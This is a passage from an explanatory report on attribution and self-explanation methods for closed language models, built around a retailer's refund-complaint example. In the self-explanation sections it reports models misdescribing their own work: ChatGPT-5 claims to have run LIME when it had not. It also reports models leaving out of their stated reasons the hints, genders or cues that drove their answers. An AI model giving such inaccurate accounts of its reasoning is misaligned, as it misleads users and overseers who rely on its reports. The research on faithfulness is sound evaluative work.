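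SPEX relies on the observation that most coefficients in language models are close to zero and the large ones usually involve only a few units. It chooses its masks in groups that add many coefficients together, so that most sums contain at most one large coefficient. It then repeats each group with certain units switched between kept and removed. A switch reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of the switched units belong to the coefficient's set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, which helps the method tolerate small errors in the outputs.

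SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20. In one 128-sentence text, the most important three-sentence interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. On long inputs, its surrogate predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a closed model, GPT-4o mini, with a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether it was true or false that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that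 the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The analysis used the model's raw score for the answer "true", so access to its text output alone would not have been enough.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research, is more cautious about SPEX, noting that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets. The paper also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked relevant pieces of text without saying which ones worked in combination.

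The larger obstacle is the number of model calls SPEX needs, about 20,000 for 100 units. The number grows slowly with length, so 1,000 units need only about one and a half times as many, but it saves little on short texts. With the settings from the experiments, the 15-sentence complaint would take more than 10,000 calls, compared with 32,768 to test every subset.

### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

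Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten with no loss of accuracy. They noticed that when a group of units interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. If three sentences interact strongly, for example, the pairs among them usually also have large coefficients. In two tasks, dropping one unit from one of the strongest interactions left a set that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

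Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time. A tree might first check whether the complaint includes the first sentence about the receipt, and check for the second only if it doesn't. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of those before them. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without querying the model again. Keeping the 200 or so largest coefficients preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

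Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for *n* units:

| Input | Masks at the lowest budget | Masks at the highest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sentences | 117 | 469 |
| 100 sentences | 1,329 | 5,315 |
| 300 words | 4,937 | 19,749 |

Their language inputs had at least 64 units, so the figures for 15 sentences are extrapolated. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, the kind of sparse linear surrogate that ContextCite uses. Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew because it cannot represent interactions. SPEX was competitive with Lasso only at the larger mask counts.

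The trees do less well when a large interaction has no smaller ones within it. The results are also harder to read, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge. A customer can understand four sentence scores, but not 200 coefficients for overlapping groups of sentences. The retailer would need to pick out the few strongest interactions and describe them in words.

### What each method needs

For the complaint with 15 sentences and 300 words, the methods compare as follows:

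| Method | Access | Calls | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on sentences | Text | 16 | Word-level detail, interactions, repeated facts |
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | 32 | Word-level detail, interactions |
| MExGen with leave-one-out | Text | 36 | Detail in unsplit sentences, interactions, repeated facts |
| ProxySPEX on sentences | Any numerical score | 117 to 469 | Word-level detail, a short explanation |
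| MExGen with C-LIME | Text | 186 | Detail in unsplit sentences, interactions, most repeated facts |
| FeatureSHAP with eight parts | Text | 256 | Detail within each part, separate scores for interactions |
| SPEX on sentences | Any numerical score | over 10,000 | Word-level detail, a short explanation |

ProxySPEX and SPEX could in principle use a text-only scalarizer, but their tests on language models used probabilities or raw scores.

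The number of calls rises when the model's answers vary at random. With 50 runs for each version of the complaint, leave-one-out takes 800 calls and MExGen with leave-one-out takes 1,800. The retailer can avoid some of these calls by running each version a few times first, then repeating only the versions that seem to change the verdict. When two sentences make the same point, it should still try removing both at once, since removing either one alone would not noticeably change the verdict.

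## Training a substitute for the closed model

Every method so far except gradient methods needs calls to the closed model for each new explanation. The retailer could instead use a model it controls. It could compute attributions on an open-weight model and assume that the closed model relies on the same sentences, or it could train an explainer, a model that learns from the closed model's outputs to pick out influential sentences. Either substitute avoids the cost of those calls, but its scores are useful only if they match the behaviour of the closed model, which made the decision.

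### Using an open-weight model as a stand-in

With an open-weight stand-in, the retailer has full access to the model on its own hardware and can run any of the earlier methods. The software can use the stand-in to re-score the closed model's letter under each altered complaint, so the stand-in doesn't have to write the same letter itself.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested this within a single model family, using small Llama models to approximate leave-one-out scores for the 70-billion-parameter version. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation with the large model's scores was 0.94 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama and 0.88 for a one-billion-parameter one. These models share much of their design and training, but a closed model may have no open model that similar to it.

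Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared models across families. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 true-or-false questions from BoolQ, each with a passage to read. For each model they recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false", then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. The table gives the median *r*² between pairs of models, which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other's account for:

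| Pairs of models | Answers (log-odds) | Effects of removing sentences | Effects of removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| One open model, one reached through an API | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

With an *r*² of 0.40, predictions of the closed model's sentence scores would still have errors about 77% as large as the spread of the scores. Repeated runs of the same models agreed well enough to allow an *r*² of at least 0.91, so random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement.

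These results look much worse than those from *AttriBoT*, where a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an *r*² of 0.88. The task probably explains more of the difference than model family does. HotpotQA surrounds a few essential sentences with many irrelevant ones, which makes it easier for two models to agree on which sentences matter. When Chlenski and colleagues stayed within one family, pairing a small Llama with three larger ones, the median was still only 0.45.

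### What agreement in answers shows

Two models can give the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose both the closed model and the stand-in reject the kettle complaint, with these invented leave-one-out scores:

| Removed sentence | Closed model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| I no longer have the receipt. | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| I would like my money back. | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The substitute's explanation would name the receipt, so it would be plausible but unfaithful to the closed model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature, and no diagnostic could predict when this would happen.

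Agreement in answers is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs that Chlenski and colleagues tested, pairs that agreed more on answers tended to agree more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But much of the agreement on answers came from both models separating true statements from false ones. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the *r*² for the log-odds fell to about 0.2, while the *r*² for attributions was between 0.51 and 0.56.

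Agreement between models doesn't show that a measure is faithful either. The open models' average attention weights correlated closely with one another (median *r*² of 0.90), but they explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing a sentence affected another model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, so it is still unclear whether gradient scores transfer better than leave-one-out scores.

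A stand-in's own attributions indicate when to trust it better than its confidence does. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and measured its support on each prompt, defined as the largest amount by which any single passage sentence favours its answer. In the third of prompts with the highest support, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. On the high-support prompts, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict a match.

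The match was poor when the closed model made a mistake that Qwen didn't. In these cases, even with high support, Qwen identified the most influential sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the closed model. This is a serious weakness for appeals, because the closed model's wrong decisions are the ones that most need explaining.

### Screening a stand-in before using it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, make a more favourable case for stand-ins. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on small models, with 1,000 perturbations per explanation, and kept over 90% of the fidelity of explaining GPT-4o directly at about 11% of the cost. Their procedure has two checks:

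1. For each task, they explain up to 50 inputs with both models. The stand-in passes if its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the direct ones, at a confidence level of 99%.
2. For each new input, they use the stand-in only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise they explain the closed model directly.

Up to 50 direct explanations sounds expensive, but the retailer could use the first 50 appeals it planned to explain anyway.

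The 90% figure can overstate how informative an explanation is, because fidelity here is how often the explanation's linear surrogate correctly predicts the closed model's answer to a perturbed input. Suppose the closed model still answers REJECT for 80% of the altered complaints, and the direct explanation predicts 88% of the answers correctly. A surrogate that always predicts REJECT would score 80%, which is 91% of the direct explanation's fidelity, without containing any information about the sentences.

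Their practical tests show that the scores do contain useful information. In one test, they removed the lowest-scoring worked examples from prompts for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using direct explanations, 55% using the stand-in's and 46% at random. The stand-in's explanations therefore achieved about two thirds of the direct explanations' improvement over random removal. That is enough for trimming prompts, where a mistake does little harm, but the retailer needs more certainty to tell a customer why it refused a refund.

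### Training an explainer on measured effects

To build a trained explainer, the retailer first computes attributions for many complaints by querying the closed model, then trains a small network to predict those attributions from the text. After that, each explanation takes one run of the network and no calls to the closed model.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers with Shapley values and finds that 5,000 training examples are enough for accurate estimates. For a prompted model, that many examples would cost $32,000 at the earlier price of $6.40 per 800-call explanation. With reliable log-probabilities and 16 calls per explanation, the total would be about $640.

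The training attributions don't all have to be precise. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) trains an explainer for models that take images and text, using Kernel SHAP estimates that are noisy but approximately unbiased. Such errors tend to cancel out over many examples, so the retailer could make fewer calls for each one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses language models as explainers and trains them on several kinds of explanation, including the effect of removing parts of the input.

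An explainer can still be wrong about a particular complaint. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn in *Selective Explanations* that trained explainers can produce misleading scores. Their method detects explanations that are likely to be poor and improves them, starting from the explainer's output. The user chooses what fraction of inputs gets this extra computation.

### How ESCI works

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, an August 2026 paper by Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, presents ESCI, a method that learns mainly from ordinary prompts and answers. Text-only access is therefore enough, and ESCI avoids measuring attributions for the training examples.

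The first stage trains an energy model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number called the energy. Low energy means that they fit together well. The software converts each sentence to an embedding, and the energy model learns to give 20,000 real pairs from the closed model lower energy than mismatched ones. The loss for each real pair is:

loss = −log [ exp(−*E*_real/0.1) / (exp(−*E*_real/0.1) + Σ exp(−*E*_mismatched/0.1)) ]

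Suppose there is one mismatched pair. If the real pair has an energy of 0.2 and the mismatched pair has an energy of 0.5, the fraction is 0.95, so the loss is small. Most of the training weight goes to pairs that combine part of a prompt with part of an answer from a different example. The rest goes to real prompts paired with answers from people or from an older language model such as GPT-2. These pairs teach the energy model to recognise the closed model's style.

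The second stage trains a small network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the answer. It gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1, and its loss is:

loss = *E*(selected sentences, answer) − *E*(remaining sentences, answer) + 0.005 × (sum of the values)

The selected sentences should fit the answer well, the remaining ones should fit it badly, and the last term discourages selecting too many. Suppose the retailer's letter says "We cannot refund a purchase without a receipt." With invented energies, selecting only the receipt sentence might give 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.005 = −0.695, and selecting only the purchase date might give 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.005 = 0.505. The first total is lower, so training pushes the interpreter towards selecting the receipt sentence.

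Every few rounds of training, the software also prompts the closed model with only the selected sentences and uses the answer to update the energy model. Rezaee and colleagues call this step optional for standard benchmarks. Training both networks took about 30 hours on two modest graphics cards.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a less obvious problem with training a selector together with a model that predicts the answer from the selection. The selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of text. For example, if it always picks the first sentence for REJECT and the second for ACCEPT, the predictor can recover every verdict even if neither sentence mattered. ESCI reduces this risk by training the energy model first and keeping it fixed for most of the interpreter's training.

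### ESCI's results

The main test of faithfulness used WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts. Each prompt listed facts as short sentences and asked the model to write a biography from them alone. For a chosen sentence of the biography, Rezaee and colleagues ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. A second model then judged how strongly each new biography entailed the chosen sentence. The difference between the two entailment scores is the faithfulness gap, and a larger gap is better:

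| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came fairly close to LIME without calling the closed model at explanation time. Rezaee and colleagues state that ESCI's gaps exceed those of the models' own explanations. This is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own explanations had the largest gap in the table.

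The Gemma results need checking. For ESCI, LIME, string matching and explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma's entailment scores are exactly 0.180 higher than Llama's with only the selected facts, and exactly 0.060 higher with only the other facts. Separate experiments on two models would be very unlikely to produce the same differences for all four methods. Until someone explains or reproduces these numbers, the Llama results are better evidence.

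The gap is also biased towards methods that select more facts. Selecting every fact would give the model all the information in one run and none in the other, which would produce a large gap without identifying which facts mattered. The negative gaps for random selection are consistent with this bias, because those selections were deliberately small.

The most revealing comparison is with string matching, which selects facts that share names, dates or other words with the biography sentence and never tests how the model responds to a change. ESCI beat string matching on entailment but did much worse on similarity between embeddings (0.023 against 0.240 on Llama) and the log-likelihood of the original sentence (0.124 against 0.725). Rezaee and colleagues point out that those two measures favour copied wording, but the model's task here was largely to copy facts.

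### Sentences that belong together

The main objection to ESCI is that it may learn which sentences belong together instead of which ones influenced the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues themselves call the method "observational attribution rather than causal modeling".

Suppose the phrase "my money back" caused the kettle rejection, but the model's letter gave the missing receipt as the reason. ESCI would select the sentence about the receipt because it matches the letter. Removing each sentence in turn and rerunning the model would reveal the mistake.

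One-word verdicts cause a different problem. "REJECT" shares no subject matter with any sentence, so the energy model would have to learn which sentences tend to accompany rejections. If customers without receipts often write "Sorry to bother you", the apology would also accompany rejections, and ESCI could select it even if deleting it never changed a verdict. Explainers trained on the measured effects of removing sentences avoid this error. ESCI's occasional queries with selected sentences provide some evidence of this kind, but far less.

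The contrasts used in training don't isolate the closed model's behaviour either. An energy model can learn to distinguish the closed model's answers from those of people or GPT-2 without learning how the closed model differs from other current models. The retailer could check this by training one explainer on the closed model's answers and another on a different model's. If both selected the same sentences for every complaint, the explanations would probably reflect the text more than the model.

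### When ESCI becomes cheaper

Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI breaks even with LIME after 20 prompts. Its training set takes 20,000 queries, and their version of LIME makes 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences. The arithmetic is correct, but LIME is an expensive method to compare with. For the 15-sentence complaint, the break-even points are:

| Alternative to ESCI | Calls per complaint | Complaints to break even |
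|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1,000 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out, 50 runs per version | 800 | 25 |
| MExGen with leave-one-out | 36 | about 556 |
| Leave-one-out, one run per version | 16 | 1,250 |

Leave-one-out also had a larger faithfulness gap (0.123) than ESCI on Llama, although that version of leave-one-out used log-probabilities. When only the model's text is available and its answers vary, the 800-call version is the fairer comparison, and ESCI then quickly makes up for the calls used to train it.

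The figure of 20,000 queries excludes the occasional extra ones made during training, so the true break-even points come somewhat later. But a retailer that screens 100,000 complaints a month already has more than enough prompts and answers, and if it can use them, the training set requires no new calls. The quality of the explanations is therefore a stronger reason to hesitate than their price.

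### When the provider updates the model

A substitute stays the same when the closed model changes. Chlenski and colleagues repeated their measurements about two months after the original run. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five new runs, but its attributions correlated with the original ones at only 0.925, so the model behind the API had evidently changed. GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between new runs and at 0.891 with the original run.

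These shifts are small compared with the differences between models, but a larger update could make a stand-in's screening results out of date. *Beyond Surface Alignment* notes that its explainer needs a new training set for every model, and ESCI also has to be trained for each one. If the retailer explained 100 appeals a month and had to collect 20,000 new answers every two months, ESCI would take 100 calls per appeal. That is still fewer than 800, but more than the 16 that leave-one-out needs when outputs are stable. The retailer could detect a change by regularly repeating leave-one-out on a fixed set of complaints with the closed model.

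The retailer could also use the substitute only to decide which sentences to test. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel do this with a small model that discards low-scoring text before the large model scores the rest. Keeping the small model's ten highest-scoring pieces of text retained 85% of those that most affected the large model's output. For a 15-sentence complaint, the retailer could test only the substitute's top four sentences on the closed model. With 50 runs for the full complaint and for each of the four altered versions, this takes 250 calls instead of 800. If the share of REJECT verdicts stays the same in all four versions, the retailer can test the remaining sentences. An outdated substitute might waste some calls or miss a sentence, but every score the customer receives would come from the closed model.

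## Asking the model to explain itself

The retailer could also ask the model why it rejected the complaint. The reply is a self-explanation, meaning scores or reasons that the model writes. This needs only text access and about one call. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, it would cost 1.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about $6.40 for the 800 calls needed for a noisy set of Shapley values.

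The retailer can ask for several kinds of explanation (these replies are invented):

| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| A score for each sentence | Receipt 0.7, purchase date 0.1, request for money 0, fault −0.1 |
| Reasons | "The policy requires proof of purchase, and the customer has none." |
| The smallest edit that would change the verdict | Change "I no longer have the receipt" to "I have the receipt". |

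A model writes an explanation of its own decision the same way it writes any other text, without testing whether removing a sentence from the input would change that decision. This is why Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider genuine introspection unlikely and call self-explanations "questionably faithful". They also warn that asking for an explanation can change the decision. A retailer that normally asks only for a verdict should therefore get the verdict first and ask for the explanation in a follow-up message.

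*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. In later comparisons, self-explanations often disagreed with SHAP about financial records, and they did better than ESCI on one of the two models tested and worse on the other.

### Scores and edits for matching records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. The study used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on seven existing benchmarks and three synthetic datasets, one of which had 105 text fields per record.

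In a single response, each model gave its answer, a score for each unit and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. The units were either whole fields or single words. Teofili and colleagues used three prompting styles:

- **Zero-shot** prompts contained only instructions.
- **Chain-of-thought** prompts also asked the model to reason step by step.
- **In-context learning** prompts added ten worked examples with explanations.

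The prompts described the form of the explanation but did not tell the model how to calculate it.

The study compared the results with those of three post-hoc methods. LEMON is a version of LIME for this task. CERTA finds a record that would get the opposite answer and copies its values into the original pair until the answer flips. MINUN looks for a short series of word edits that flips the answer.

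To test the scores, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the units, starting with the highest-scored, and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A smaller area is better because it means accuracy fell faster. To test the edits, they ran the model on the edited records and counted how often its answer flipped.

| Test | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
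|---|---|---|
| Deletion measure, fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Deletion measure, words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Share of field edits that flip the answer | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

The design of the edit comparison favours the post-hoc methods. CERTA keeps changing the records until the model's answer flips, so its success rate of 1 is unsurprising, whereas a self-explaining model gets one attempt and can't check it. The deletion measure has the usual bias towards methods that alter the input as the test does. It also relies on F1, which compares the model's answers with the correct ones, so an explanation scores worse if it identifies an influential field whose removal corrects a wrong answer. But the post-hoc methods did better with all three models, so these weaknesses probably don't account for the whole gap.

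The self-explanations were also inconsistent. The rank correlation between field scores from different prompting styles was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields often had almost no correlation with the average scores of the words in them. Worked examples made the field explanations of ChatGPT-5 and Llama more faithful but made little difference to Claude's.

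Teofili and colleagues also checked whether each model's edits changed the fields it had scored highly. The edited fields held 72% to 78% of the total score for ChatGPT-5, 28% to 43% for Claude and 6% to 34% for Llama. By these figures ChatGPT-5 was the most consistent model, although Teofili and colleagues name Claude in their text.

Claude's scores were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is the most worrying result for appeals. Without worked examples, the deletion measure was 0.47 to 0.48 worse for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was close to zero for CERTA and the hybrid methods.

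### When ChatGPT-5 described running LIME

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model to describe exactly how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 replies per model. ChatGPT-5 most often wrote that it had run LIME, and it supplied the formulas for the kernel and the linear surrogate. But it had not run LIME, and in some replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

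Claude wrote that it had not run the full LIME algorithm and described a simpler rule, which gave positive scores to fields where the records disagreed and negative scores to fields where they agreed. Llama's account changed from record to record, with methods ranging from word-embedding similarity to counting shared tokens.

Claude's account is more believable, but it is also a self-explanation, so it doesn't prove that Claude followed the rule. If the retailer's model writes that it calculated the sentence scores with LIME, the retailer should not repeat this to a customer.

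### Ellmer

Self-explanations can still help to decide what to test. Ellmer, the hybrid method that Teofili and colleagues propose, uses them to narrow the search before a post-hoc method runs:

1. It asks the model for scores with each of the three prompting styles.
2. It takes the highest-scored units from each reply and keeps those that appear most often. For words, it starts with five.
3. If the scores of the selected units add up to less than 0.5, it adds more units.
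4. It runs LEMON, CERTA or MINUN on the selected units only.

On the deletion measure, Ellmer with CERTA was on average within 0.01 of CERTA alone. The size of the saving is less clear, because the abstract reports an up to tenfold saving, while the results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

For the 15-sentence complaint, the retailer could ask the model for scores in three ways, keep the five sentences that appear most often, and run leave-one-out on those. With 50 runs per version, this takes 303 calls instead of 800. Like a shortlist from a substitute model, this one may omit a sentence that mattered.

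### Checking a proposed edit

A proposed edit is the easiest kind of self-explanation to check. The retailer sends the edited complaint in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier verdict can't influence the new one. If the model's output is stable, the check takes one call.

An edit can pass the check without being informative. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four fields. They ran each model on every combination of field values, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

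When simply asked for an edit that would flip the prediction, the models usually succeeded, but by changing far too much. Edits by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, always worked, but on average they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by 16% of the possible range for incomes, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To get a house price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

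Asking for the smallest possible edit reduced the average share of edits that worked on the income dataset from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest sufficient edit more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

The retailer can make an oversized edit more informative by undoing parts of it. Suppose the model's edit adds a receipt, moves the purchase date to yesterday and removes the request for money, and the verdict changes to ACCEPT. The retailer can reverse each change separately, which takes three more calls. If only removing the receipt brings back REJECT, the other two changes were unnecessary.

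### Reasons that leave out an influence

Written reasons are harder to check than edits because they can fail in two ways. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites something that did not.

A common test of whether a model's explanation is complete adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model answers C only when given the hint, a complete explanation should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Luo and colleagues found lower rates in two newer but small models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

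The rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight reasoning models in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. A user whose provider hides the full reasoning would miss many of these acknowledgements. But the study counted keywords, so its figures may include texts that mention a hint only to dismiss it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of explanations faithful and another rated 82.6%, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

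Hints in real use are often less obvious than "the answer is C". *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 samples with cues about what the user preferred. The models acknowledged a cue in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the preference, or when the cue came from a software tool's output instead of the user's message. For the retailer, such a cue might be a "frequent complainer" note in the customer's account. The model could act on the note but give the missing receipt as its only reason.

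### Changing one concept at a time

Concept-level tests look for such influences without planting a hint. A concept is a piece of information, such as a person's age or gender, that can appear in several words. The tester changes it throughout the text, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 compare two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B). Over 100 runs, the model preferred B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred B 30% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender.

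The full method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question and writes versions in which one concept has changed.
2. The tester runs the original model on each version, 50 times in the experiments.
3. Each concept gets two numbers: how far changing it shifts the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations cite it as a reason.
4. The correlation between these numbers across concepts measures faithfulness.

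Matton and colleagues measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Luo and colleagues use a simpler distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For the nursing example, this gives:

½ × (|0.70 − 0.26| + |0.30 − 0.74|) = 0.44

Gender therefore has an effect of 0.44 and a mention rate of 0.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error. It was lower on 30 medical questions, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 in the same order. One medical question described a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

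The researchers also found an influence that earlier work had not reported. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asked which man was incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The references had apparently made these two models more cautious, but the models left this out of their explanations.

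The retailer could run the same test on a signed complaint by changing "Mary" to "Mark" throughout. The input for 50 runs of each version would cost about 80 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. The retailer needs to choose the names carefully, because a new name can also suggest a different age or nationality.

Luo and colleagues use concepts to change the decision itself. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, have a second model remove from the input every concept that the explanation did not credit, and then ask the original model again in a fresh conversation. If the explanation does not mention the customer's gender, the second answer can't depend on it, provided the second model removes every trace of it.

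On questions with planted hints, the method raised the correlation between effects and mentions from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. On social-bias questions, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B. The method doesn't correct unsound explanations. It also can't explain the original kettle decision, because it replaces that decision with a new one.

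### The case for written reasons

Despite these failures, a written reason can express things that sentence scores can't. Suppose the policy accepts complaints without a receipt if the customer gives an order number. The model could write, "There is no receipt, and the customer has not given an order number." No attribution method can score the order number, because the complaint doesn't contain one. A written reason can also include a rule that combines several facts, such as the purchase date and the length of the warranty.

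If a reason describes the model's real criteria, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly real records that differed in at most two fields. Five other language models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

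gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. Across datasets, the average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes predictions.

An explanation could also help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the case. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Self-explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model's own criteria, but most of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could produce.

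In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men.

### Scores in words compared with written reasons

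People may benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Some persuasive details led participants to abandon a correct guess.

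In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with attributions from MExGen, which they turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions:

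| Explanation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Highest-scored sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scored sentence with its top words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scored words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Sentence attributions therefore helped more than the reasons a model gave after answering, which the retailer would get by sending a follow-up message. More fluent wording did not help. This ranking may not hold for other tasks. In Hong and Roth's first study, which used yes/no questions, reasons written after the answer were about as helpful as step-by-step reasoning to language models making predictions.

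The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also comes partly from the facts it contains. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and GPT-5 mini could use this to answer a question about when that office opened. Such facts are useful, but they describe the passage rather than how the model makes decisions.

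### Using an explanation as a hypothesis

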